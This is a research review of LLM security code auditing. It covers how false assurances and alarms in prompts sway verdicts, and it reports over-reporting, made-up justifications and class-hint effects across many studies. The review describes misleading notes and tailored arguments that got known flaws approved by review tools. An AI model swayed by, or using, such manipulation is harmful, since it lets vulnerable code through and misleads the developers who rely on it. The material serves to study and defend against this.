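Sonnet's gain is harder to explain this way. Its d′ under the neutral prompt is 0.23, and no threshold can bring a model with that d′ above an average of 54.5%. Under the assurance its d′ is 0.57, but chance could have produced the increase of 0.34, which has a standard error of about 0.25 by a rough calculation. The neutral d′ depends on very few files, because Sonnet cleared only about 6 of the vulnerable files and 11 of the patched ones.

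The strong assurance is also narrower than the neutral prompt, which covers any vulnerability in a file that is typically hundreds of lines long. Under the strong assurance, the model has to confirm only that one class is absent, so it could rate some other bug in a patched file as likely and still answer no. The strong alarm names the class too, and under it Sonnet cleared 9.7% of the patched files and Opus 7.9%. Naming the class is therefore not enough by itself to produce the gain, although the strong alarm also states that the flaw exists, which could cancel any benefit from naming the class.

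Finally, some of the alerts that disappeared may have been correct, since many of Opus's alerts on patched files pointed to other real bugs. The average counts every patched file that the model judged safe as a success, including any where the assurance led the model to drop a correct alert.

### Whether the explanations were right

Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked the explanations that the models gave for correct detections. Under the neutral prompt, the share of wrong explanations ranged from 46% for Opus to 71% for the worst model.

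The models' explanations were correct more often under the strong assurance. The share of correct explanations rose from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini correctly explained eight of its nine remaining detections.

Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives the share of vulnerable files that the model flagged with a correct description of the flaw. If the audited explanations are typical, this share went from 52% to 55% for Opus and from 41% to 44% for Sonnet. The differences are too small to call an improvement, but there is no sign that either model lost correct findings overall. Their detection rates fell because they gave fewer correct verdicts for wrong reasons. GPT-4o-mini did lose correct findings. Even if its explanations under the neutral prompt were the worst of the six, the assurance reduced its share from about 28% to 3%.

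Newer models have the same problem with explanations. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), two security experts read the answers of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 on 64 patched pairs. The flaw in each pair was a use after free, in which the program uses memory it has already released. The models gave the right verdict 46% to 60% of the time but identified the true class of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. About 60% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with claims that were made up or could not be confirmed from the code shown.

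Some of those claims were assurances from the model itself. Sonnet 5 judged one Linux kernel function safe on the grounds that other code always calls it with a valid pointer, a practice it described as "an accepted kernel convention". The code it had been shown did not establish this.

The main causes of the false alarms in the patched files were missed checks and misread code. Of the false alarms that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined, 40% occurred because the model missed a check in the file, and 39% because it misdescribed what the code does. For instance, Opus reported an integer overflow in the image library ImageMagick, in an expression that multiplies a width by a height. It treated the expression as multiplying first and then converting the result to a larger type, but in C the conversion comes first, so the overflow can't happen.

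### True and false notes about the same operation

Liu and Gao studied claims that give the model a particular line to check, unlike a general claim such as "This code is free of SQL injection." They wrote a static analyzer for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function, such as array accesses, divisions and memory copies. For each operation, it records which conditions are guaranteed to hold at that point and which the function does not guarantee.

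For the unpatched `set_label`, a true note would say that `len` has no upper limit when `memcpy` runs. A false assurance might say that line 2 checks `len`, when line 2 is the `memcpy` call. For the patched version, a false alarm would say that the check is missing. Liu and Gao wrote similar false notes so that a model could refute them by reading the function.

The experiments compared six conditions on a main set of 187 PrimeVul pairs (374 functions). Some conditions apply to fewer functions because giving a false assurance means saying that a missing check is present, which is only possible for functions that lack one.

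| Condition | Notes shown to the model | Functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | None | 374 |
| C1 | Every note from the analyzer, all true | 374 |
| C2 | True notes about the operations that the fix affects | 189 |
| C3 | True notes about missing guarantees elsewhere in the function | 183 |
| C4 | False assurances, on vulnerable versions only | 83 |
| C5 | False alarms, on patched versions only | 97 |

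The study covers 916 pairs, including three further sets used for replication and testing remedies. It comprises 16,572 audits across eleven model configurations from four vendors. The prompt included instructions to reason step by step, cite line numbers and give the verdict last.

True notes did not significantly improve accuracy. Showing all of them raised it by 2 points in both configurations tested, and showing only those about the operations affected by the fix raised it by 4 to 6 points. True notes about other operations made no difference.

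These small averages can hide larger changes. With reasoning turned on, deepseek-flash cleared 13 points more of the patched functions and detected 4 points fewer of the vulnerable ones when it saw relevant true notes. Any note, true or false, draws attention to an operation. Liu and Gao therefore compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that mainly the truth of the notes differed. Comparing false notes with no notes would have combined the effect of the falsehood with the effect of the added attention.

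| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, true notes | Vulnerable functions detected, false assurances | Patched functions cleared, true notes | Patched functions cleared, false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

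When given false assurances of safety, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had detected with true notes, and detected one that it had previously missed. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was similar in size but was based on only 29 functions and was not significant. The other two models flagged most functions regardless of the notes, and their results hardly changed.

Surprisingly, falsely telling the models that a check was missing made all four judge more of the patched functions safe (last two columns). The increase was significant for deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash. Liu and Gao's explanation is that the alarm directs the model to the operation, where it finds the check and concludes that the tool is wrong. That would also fit Alexopoulos and colleagues' finding that many ordinary false alarms come from overlooking a check.

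### How often the models disputed the notes

The written answers support this explanation, at least for most of the models. An automatic search for statements rejecting a note showed that deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. The figures for kimi-k3 were 61% and 24%. The search rarely flagged an answer that did not dispute the note, but it missed about a quarter of real disputes, so the true rates are higher. Two language models also labeled a sample of the answers, and their labels showed more disputes of false alarms than of false assurances. The first author labeled 20 of those answers and agreed with both models.

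The models usually responded to an alarm by going to the line in question and quoting the check. They were more likely to repeat an assurance as fact and move on. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing 45% of the false assurances and 36% of the false alarms. False assurances did not mislead it in the main set.

False assurances could be harder to refute than false alarms, since showing that a check is absent may require reading the whole function. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes again and asked it only to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it had apparently accepted many assurances during the audits that it could have refuted. The gap was larger when they counted functions instead of claims. Among 57 pairs, the model refuted every false claim for 36 of the vulnerable versions and 48 of the patched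 ones. The difficulty of refuting assurances therefore probably explains part of the asymmetry.

In the same test, when the notes were true, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted only 2% of the assurances but 45% of the alarms. It told true assurances from false ones much better than it told true alarms from false ones. Some of the disputes in the audits may therefore reflect a general disbelief in alarms, which is correct when the alarm is false, rather than careful checking.

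### Measuring the asymmetry

Accuracy can be misleading here, because a model that flags 95% of patched functions has almost no room to be misled by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts toward what the notes claimed:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable versions

Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on patched versions

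Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If false assurances changed 10% of verdicts to "safe" and false alarms changed 10% to "vulnerable", the asymmetry would be zero. If the false alarms also changed 10% to "safe", it would be 0.20.

They devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, which had a mean asymmetry of 0.13. Because the measure might have been fitted to those results, they wrote down a prediction and an analysis plan before running seven new models. The plan was internal, and no outside party confirmed its date.

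The results matched the prediction, with a mean asymmetry of 0.16 over the seven new models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and positive values in six of them. False assurances moved verdicts toward "safe" by 11 points on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6. Detection fell significantly in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points, with the largest drops in glm-5.2 and kimi-k3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

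Only kimi-k2.6 was unaffected by either kind of note. It flagged 79% of the functions under true notes, so it was unlikely to follow a note saying the code was safe, and there was little room for a note saying the code was vulnerable to raise the rate.

These effects vary from sample to sample. Qwen-plus appeared unaffected by false assurances in the main set but lost 11 points in a later set of 300 pairs. Deepseek-chat lost 6 points in that later set, which was not significant. Pooling the separate sets, which Liu and Gao decided to do only afterwards, gives a loss of 8 points for each model. That is probably closer to the typical effect than the 19-point maximum.

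### Threshold shift or selective trust

Shahriar and colleagues concluded that context raises or lowers a model's overall threshold for flagging code as vulnerable. Liu and Gao argue that this can't be the full explanation when a model can check the claim against the code. If context only shifted the threshold, they say, models would follow false assurances and false alarms equally.

The threshold account does not require equal movement. An assurance could move the threshold further than an alarm does, just as praise for smooth pipelines had a much larger effect than a warning about breaches. The same shift in threshold also changes more verdicts when many functions lie close to it, and vulnerable and patched functions may differ in how many lie close to it. A positive asymmetry alone therefore does not rule out a threshold shift.

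The direction of the changes is better evidence, because lowering the threshold can't make a model flag fewer patched functions, yet false alarms had that effect on average. The threshold account could still hold if some models respond in reverse, as GPT-5.2 did when it flagged less code after a scan had marked it "VULNERABLE". Deepseek-flash might be such a model, since it had slightly fewer detections and many fewer false alarms with notes about missing checks.

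That reply doesn't work for deepseek-chat. In Liu and Gao's comparisons, the notes differ both in whether they are true and in whether they say a check is missing or present. On vulnerable functions, the true notes report a missing check and the false ones claim it exists. On patched functions, the true notes usually list the check and the false ones deny it. Notes reporting a missing check went with more detections in vulnerable code (75% against 64%) and fewer false alarms in patched code (roughly 21% against 33%). A threshold shift would raise both rates or lower both, so it can't explain these results. The averages for the seven new models show the same pattern.

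Both findings can be right, because the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Shahriar and colleagues gave the models only a label, with no evidence to check and no room to reason before answering. Liu and Gao's notes named a variable and often a line, and the model worked through the function before reaching a verdict. A specific warning, even a false one, is useful to a model that reasons first because it narrows down where to look.

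Alexopoulos and colleagues used prompts closer to the bare labels. The prompts named a class of flaw but no line, and the model gave its verdict before its explanation. Haiku's detections fell by 60 points and its false alarms by 63, which looks much like a threshold shift. In the researchers' tests of deployed review tools, blunt assurances almost never got a known flaw approved, but arguments tailored to the code usually did, which suggests that specific claims matter.

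Liu and Gao's prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models a reason to believe all of the notes. They still believed assurances that the code was safe more than warnings that it was vulnerable, so the authority of the source doesn't explain the asymmetry. In other settings, models readily accept bad tool output. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a test of 14 models, found that agents adopted corrupted results more than a third of the time for each of three tools, and 68% of the time for web search.

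The studies also used different models. Liu and Gao tested only models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, mostly with reasoning turned off, so it is unknown whether the leading American models trust assurances selectively. Liu and Gao also chose short functions with flaws that a local check can fix. In a larger program the check may be in another file, and refuting either kind of claim would take more work.

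Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would show the same models the same functions, with either a bare label or a claim about a specific line, and ask for the verdict before the reasoning in one run and after it in another. If false alarms backfired only when the model could reason about a specific line, that would support Liu and Gao's explanation. If they also backfired as bare labels, a general distrust of alarms would be more likely. Liu and Gao's best remedy for false assurances is to check each claim in a separate call before the audit.

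## Over-reporting when a model is asked to find a bug

A model told to find the vulnerability in some code may report one simply because the request presupposes that there is one. This over-reporting can mean flagging safe code or inventing a flaw. People often call it a bias toward "yes", but that phrase also covers two other problems. Some models flag most code however the request is worded, so the wording doesn't cause their false alarms. Models can also be right that a function is vulnerable but describe a flaw it doesn't have.

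Each problem calls for different evidence. Researchers can measure a model's default by counting how often it flags safe code under a neutral prompt. To detect over-reporting, they have to keep the code fixed and change the request. To find wrong reasons, they have to check the model's explanations.

### Default flagging rates

*How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the default behavior of two small open models on 2,740 Java test programs, of which 1,325 were safe. The prompt told the model to identify security vulnerabilities and return a "found" field set to true or false, so it could report finding nothing. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged all but eight of the safe programs (99.4%). Qwen3-8B flagged 76.3%, but its rate depended heavily on the class of flaw each program was written to test.

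| Class of flaw | Programs | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 251 | 100% | 100% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 504 | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 455 | 88.2% | 76.6% |
| Weak randomness (CWE-330) | 493 | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| Weak encryption (CWE-327) | 246 | 89.2% | 53.4% |
| Trust boundary violation (CWE-501) | 126 | 25.3% | 25.6% |
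| Insecure cookie (CWE-614) | 67 | 8.3% | 0% |

Qwen caught nearly every SQL injection, but only because it flagged nearly every program in that group. For weak randomness and trust boundary violations, its recall and false positive rate were almost equal, so it barely distinguished vulnerable programs from safe ones. It did best on weak encryption, where its recall was 36 percentage points higher than its false positive rate. For insecure cookies, it usually answered "safe" and missed 92% of the vulnerable programs.

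The request was the same for every class, so compliance with it can't explain these differences. Chen and colleagues think the model reacts to text that it associates with a class of flaw, such as a call that runs a system command. That would fit the table. However, the safe programs use many of the same calls as the vulnerable ones, which probably makes these rates higher than they would be on ordinary code.

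Most of the models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested also flagged nearly all patched files under a neutral prompt, so high default flagging rates are not limited to small models.

### Requests for an explanation and a repair

The most direct tests of requests that presuppose a fault come from outside security research. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked three models whether correct Python functions met their written requirements. The functions came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three public sets of short programming problems. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

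GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 11.0% when asked for a repair as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell from 78.0% under the shortest prompt to 67.0% under the longest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 59.1% to 53.0%.

Because all the code was correct, this experiment couldn't show whether the longer prompts also helped the models catch real bugs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) therefore added a buggy version of each program and tested five models on more than 1,400 samples. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

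| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair | MBPP, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
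| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

All five models rejected more correct code when the prompt asked for a repair than when it asked only for a verdict. GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, the number of correct solutions it rejected rose from 43 to 120, and its average accuracy on correct and buggy code fell from 86% to 63%. It also caught the 4 buggy solutions it had previously accepted, but it had already caught nearly all the bugs when asked only for a verdict, so judging more strictly could bring little benefit.

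The effect is less certain for some of the other models. Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt a second time as the baseline for a repair-based filter. Claude rejected 36.0% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the first run and 46.0% in the second. Gemini rejected 34.1% and then 25.0%, which is no higher than its rate with the verdict-only prompt. GPT-4o's two rates, 73.2% and 70.7%, are close together. Under the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval solutions in the 2025 paper and 26% in the 2026 paper, but the increase from that starting point is large in both.

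In the longest prompt, the yes or no comes first, and the explanation and repair follow only if the answer is no. Writing the explanation therefore can't have led GPT-4o to reject the code. It seems more likely that the instructions for handling faulty code made "no" the expected answer.

Prompt length is a less convincing explanation. Another prompt in the 2025 study told the model to describe what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. This prompt was also longer than the verdict-only prompt, but it didn't ask for a repair. With it, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval solutions rose to 85.4%, while Claude's stayed at 78.0%. The test included no buggy code, so it can't show whether GPT-4o became more accurate or only more lenient.

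In the later study, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task. Models rarely objected to style or speed. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it had rejected code that it defended in the explanation.

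Both studies test whether code meets a stated requirement, not whether it is secure. A security reviewer often has no comparable list of requirements, so a model doing security review could invent more of them, but neither study measured this. The closest security evidence is Shahriar and colleagues' comparison of task wordings, in which asking the model to find violations of coding guidelines raised both recall and false positives.

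### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A model that flags nearly everything will be right about nearly every vulnerable function, whether or not it has noticed the flaw. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models correctly flag vulnerable code without identifying the flaw. They gave ten models 114 vulnerable samples and their patched versions, along with related code such as the functions that call them. They then used GPT-5 to compare each model's stated cause with a reference diagnosis that human experts had checked.

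Across two prompts, 30.3% of 2,394 correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. The experts also reviewed 400 of GPT-5's comparisons, and correcting for the errors they found would lower the share to about 29%. Under the basic prompt, which named no class of flaw, the share was 34.6%, and even Grok 4 gave a wrong explanation for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts. These figures include correct "safe" verdicts, so they aren't quite the share of detected flaws that a model misdescribed.

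Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer example of how a high flagging rate can inflate recall. Under the basic prompt, its recall was over 80%, meaning it flagged at least 92 of the 114 vulnerable samples. But its "reasoning recall", the share of vulnerable samples that it both flagged and explained correctly, was under 10%, or at most 11 samples.

Stronger models also make this kind of mistake. One function reads past the end of a buffer because of a call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a given length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable but blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice".

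The measured accuracy of a model's explanations depends heavily on how strictly researchers judge them. Jin and Chen found that when GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval solutions, its explanation matched the recorded type of bug in only 59% of cases. In one of their examples of a mismatch, a function that counts digits stops its loop at 12 instead of 0. The model identified this condition and said that the loop should continue to 0, but Jin and Chen counted the diagnosis as wrong because the model described the bug as missing logic rather than a wrong value. Lu and colleagues compare causes, which is closer to what a programmer needs to know.

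### False reports from whole projects

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tools on 24 open-source projects or large parts of them, including sections of the Linux kernel. Five were specialized tools built around language models, two were general coding agents, and four were traditional static analyzers. Of the 6,442 warnings sampled, 5,896 (about 92%) were false.

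The traditional analyzers produced 1,888 of those false reports. They contain no language model, so the wording of a request can't affect them. One of them, CodeQL, issued 6,345 warnings about one multimedia project, mostly because it flagged missing checks that the project's conventions make unnecessary. Many false reports are therefore not enough to show a bias toward "yes".

Li and colleagues also classified the causes of these errors. In 3,734 cases (63%), the tool treated harmless code as relevant to a vulnerability. Throughout its analysis, for example, one model treated a C++ variable called `new` as newly allocated memory that might be null. Another 861 reports were wrong because the tool didn't follow the program across functions or files, and 543 because it missed code such as a check or a later release of memory.

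These totals depend heavily on one tool, IRIS running on GPT-4, which produced 1,870 of the false reports. Harmless code accounted for 88% of its errors, compared with 42% for the coding agent Claude Code. Missing context caused another 19% of Claude Code's errors, and overlooked safeguards caused 18%.

Li and colleagues attributed only four of the 5,896 false reports to failure to follow the prompt. However, they chose this category only if no other cause applied, and it doesn't cover a model that follows the prompt too readily. The study therefore can't show how many of the false reports were due to over-reporting.

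A comparison of the two agents comes closer to answering that question. Codex (running on GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running on Claude Sonnet 4.6) looked for the same types of flaws in the same projects.

| Agent | Reports | Judged real | Judged false | Projects with no reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 44 | 35 | 9 | 6 of 24 |
| Claude Code | 131 | 28 | 103 | 0 of 24 |

Claude Code reported at least one flaw in every project. In the six projects where Codex reported nothing, Claude Code made 30 reports, all judged false. An agent that continues an audit until it finds something would be expected to produce this result, but simple mistakes about the code could also produce it.

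Codex also labeled the reports, including its own, which is a concern. Li and colleagues checked 621 labels by hand and found 94% correct. They sampled up to five real and five false reports for each tool and project, which included all 44 of Codex's reports.

Codex's restraint led it to miss more real vulnerabilities in some settings. In a separate test on known vulnerabilities, Codex found 66 of 110 in C and C++ and Claude Code found 65, but in Java Codex found 99 of 155 and Claude Code found 127.

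Li and colleagues attribute Codex's lower false report rate to more careful checking, because it used tools 32 times per report, compared with 21 for Claude Code. But Codex used tools less overall (1,415 times, compared with 2,702), so its higher ratio could simply reflect how few reports it made.

### When vulnerable code is rare

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. A model with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 will produce

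10 × 0.9 = 9 true reports

9,990 × 0.3 = 2,997 false reports.

Only 0.3% of the reports are true. On a benchmark with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, 75% of the same model's reports would be true. For half of its reports to be true in the real program, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

If a more alarming prompt raised both the true-positive and false-positive rates by 10 percentage points, the model would find one more vulnerable function and produce 999 more false reports. The assumed false-positive rate of 0.3 may be too high for ordinary code that contains nothing suspicious, but even a rate of 0.03 would give about 300 false reports for 9 true ones.

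Someone also has to check the reports. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on 355 warnings, or about 25 minutes each, including time to classify the causes. At that rate, checking 3,006 reports would take about 1,270 hours.

A team might ask another model to decide which reports are urgent, but models can overstate risk at that stage too. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on the records of 384 known vulnerabilities, using twelve prompting methods. The models assessed factors such as whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw, and a fixed decision tree turned these assessments into one of four urgency levels.

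All four models overstated the urgency more often than they understated it, and three of them gave more overly urgent results than correct ones. Gemini did better, with about 22,200 correct results and 11,900 that were too urgent, but it also understated the urgency more often than the others. The models saw descriptions of real vulnerabilities rather than code, so this isn't evidence that they invent flaws. It does suggest that some models tend to overstate urgency even when they aren't asked to find a bug. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the models may be risk-averse or have seen too many serious vulnerabilities in training, but they don't test either explanation.

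### Models that report too little

Other results show under-reporting. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a model plant one, three, five or nine flaws of different classes in files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. They then asked five models to list every class present. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94.4% of the flaws when there was one per file, 62.2% with three, 54.3% with five and 46.4% with nine, or about four per file on average in the last case.

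Pushkar and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to give up after finding a few problems. This is compatible with over-reporting, because a model can be quick to call a file vulnerable and still stop its list too early. A short list of findings is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a file is safe.

The drop has another possible explanation. The study counts a flaw as present whenever the planting model was told to insert it. If that model often failed to insert all nine, the measured recall would fall even if the reviewing models found every flaw that was there.

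The Python results are also less clear. Llama 3.3's recall rose from 51.1% with one flaw to 59.4% with nine, and recall didn't decline steadily for most of the other models either. Mistral's Python figures do decline, but they match its C figures to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

Precision was close to 100% in nearly every setting, so the models almost never named a class of flaw that the researchers hadn't planted. That is very different from the high false positive rates in other studies. The published results cover only files with planted flaws, so they don't show how often the models would have reported a flaw in a clean file.

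Some models tend to answer "safe" even when asked for a single verdict. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V3.1 flagged only a third of the vulnerable C and C++ functions under the neutral prompt. A general rule of discounting models' vulnerability reports would be a mistake for a model like this, which already misses most flaws.

### Possible causes

Training data can make a model flag more code by default, at least if the model is small. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on C and C++ examples labeled vulnerable or safe. Its false positive rate on the Java programs rose from 76% to 87% after about 3,100 examples, and to 100% with the full set of about 70,700. The smaller set contained nothing about insecure cookies, but training on it raised the false positive rate for that class from 0% to 81%, which suggests that the model had become more likely to flag code in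 general.

Chen and colleagues believe that the model had memorized superficial features of vulnerable code. To test this, they gave the model trained on the smaller set the same Java programs as syntax trees, which represent the code's structure. Its false positive rate fell from 87% to 58%, but recall also fell, from 95% to 72%, so much of the change was another shift in threshold. These experiments show that extra training on artificial examples can cause indiscriminate flagging, but not that the original training data caused Qwen's high initial rate.

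Instruction following has more direct support, because researchers have changed the request while keeping the code the same. Jin and Chen's results for GPT-4o are the clearest example. These studies did not test whether it helps to say explicitly that an empty report is acceptable. Allowing "false" as an answer is not always enough, since Llama 3.1 8B had that option and still flagged 99.4% of the safe programs.

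Many false reports may occur simply because the model misunderstood the code. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify 2,846 wrong explanations. In all ten models, the most common problems were misreading the code and faulty logic, such as arguing that a flaw exists while ignoring an existing check. Invented variables and function calls were less common. A model that overlooks a check may flag the code however the request is worded, although a request that presupposes a flaw could also make the model less likely to look for the check.

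Developers train models partly on people's ratings of how helpful their answers are, which could also contribute to over-reporting. A rater may prefer a list of bugs to a statement that there are none, especially if checking the list would take hours. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. A test would compare the same model before and after this training, using safe code and the same neutral prompt.

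## Tests of naming a vulnerability class in the prompt

A reviewer who knows which class of flaw to look for can skip most of the code. To check for SQL injection, the reviewer can find the database commands and trace their inputs. For `set_label`, asking whether the function writes past the end of a buffer leads almost directly to the `memcpy` line. But naming a class also suggests that someone already suspects it, and it gives the model a reason to ignore everything else. If `set_label` also built a database command from user input, a model asked only about buffers could leave that out and still follow its instructions.

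A hint is correct if the code contains the class of flaw it names, and wrong otherwise. A prompt can also list several candidate classes, as in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), which asks whether a snippet contains any of six CWE classes. An auditor can instead run a separate pass for each class. If the code has a single flaw, one pass then has a correct hint and the others have wrong ones.

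Nearly all the experiments use correct hints. Some studies include the hint in every prompt, so they can't measure its effect. *Representation Matters* (2026), for instance, always supplies the class name and the operations to inspect.

### Audits of four WordPress plugins

Neef and colleagues tested correct hints on whole programs. They chose four WordPress plugins, each with a recently published flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in.

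| Plugin | Known flaw | Lines of PHP | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FormGent | Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) | 330,925 | All six models at least once |
| Popup Builder Block | SQL injection | 12,156 | Mostly the commercial models |
| Responsive Lightbox | Stored cross-site scripting (a saved script that runs in visitors' browsers) | 17,462 | No model |
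| W3 Total Cache | Remote code execution | 351,690 | Mostly the self-hosted models |

Six models, working as agents with access to the full source code, each audited every plugin with five prompts. The shortest contained only "Find vuln." and instructions for reporting the results. Two others, one simple and one with a detailed four-step workflow, were requests for flaws in the OWASP Top 10, a well-known ranking of web application risks. The last two were the same except that they named the true vulnerability class instead of the OWASP Top 10. All the prompts included an instruction not to browse the internet, because some agents had looked up the published vulnerability reports in early trials.

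Running each combination of model, prompt and plugin three times produced 360 reports containing more than 1,600 findings. In the table, an outcome is consistent if a model found the known flaw in all three runs of a prompt on a plugin, or missed it in all three.

| Model | Known flaw found | Consistent outcomes | Known flaw found, without Responsive Lightbox | Consistent outcomes, without Responsive Lightbox |
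| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% | 84% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 95% | 64% | 93% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 75% | 64% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 (in Codex) | 47% | 85% | 62% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 50% | 49% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 50% | 47% | 33% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. No model ever found the flaw in Responsive Lightbox, so including that plugin lowers every detection rate but raises every consistency rate. On the other three plugins, the two Qwen models gave the same outcome three times for only a third of the prompt-plugin combinations.

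Prompts that named the true class did better overall than those that didn't, while the added workflow made little difference. The simple prompt that named the class was the best of the five for three of the six models, and Claude did best with the two prompts that named the class. MiniMax was an exception, doing best with the simple OWASP prompt and worst with the detailed prompt that named the class.

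These differences between individual models are weak evidence. Each combination of model and prompt covers only 12 audits, so a single changed outcome moves the detection rate by 8 percentage points. The three commercial models found the FormGent flaw with every prompt and never found the one in Responsive Lightbox, so any benefit from the hint had to come from the other two plugins.

Claude and the Qwen models reported several times as many findings as Gemini and GPT-5.4. Their reports were shorter when the prompt named a class, and Neef and colleagues conclude that a narrow scope reduces unrelated or invented findings. It probably reduces unrelated ones, since a request for one class should produce a shorter report. But the researchers checked the reports only for the known flaw, so it is unknown whether a narrow scope also reduces invented findings.

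The study's main limitation as a guide to practice is that the hint was always correct. Neef and colleagues accept this because an auditor who doesn't know the class could repeat the prompt for each of the most common ones. But covering just these four classes would take four audits per plugin, three of them with a wrong hint, and the study ran only the one with the correct hint. A fair test would compare the combined results of all four hinted audits with those of four general audits, and would count all the false reports.

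The prompt named cross-site scripting, the correct vulnerability class, in 36 of the 90 audits of the Responsive Lightbox plugin, and none of them found the flaw. The plugin escapes the user's input, which makes it harmless, but then alters the escaped text in a way that lets an attacker's script back in. According to their reasoning logs, the models that examined this code decided that escaping had made cross-site scripting impossible. Some models may have skipped the code because the flaw is exploitable only with a setting that is off by default.

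### Other tests with correct hints

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that is harder to dispute, because an agent had to write a working attack and so gained nothing by inventing a flaw. The benchmark contains 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. An attack counted if it worked on the current version and failed on a patched one, or if it visibly broke the running system.

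Without a hint, eight agents found flaws worth $9,700 in total. When the prompt named the correct CWE class, the total rose to $18,705. For one flaw, which let a user delete another organization's projects, the hint was "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", which is close to an instruction to log in as one user and try to change another's data. The dollar totals may exaggerate the effect. The agents succeeded in only 13 of 320 combinations of agent and flaw without the hint, so a few expensive flaws could account for much of the increase.

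Earlier work tested class-specific instructions on single functions. In *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis*, Ceka, Valecha and colleagues (2024) compared a basic question, "Is the example vulnerable or non-vulnerable?", with eight prompts about the function's recorded class. Some gave only the CWE number or the official description, and others gave worked examples or checks written by GPT-4. A later revision covers OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. The table shows the best result for each class on 260 patched pairs.

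| Class | Pairs | Best prompt and model | Both halves right | Gain over the basic question | Gain in recall minus false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 95 | GPT-4's instructions, o1 | 60.4% | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 38 | Official description with an example, R1 | 37.7% | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| Null pointer (CWE-476) | 70 | CWE number only, R1 | 32.4% | 11.6 | 17.0 |
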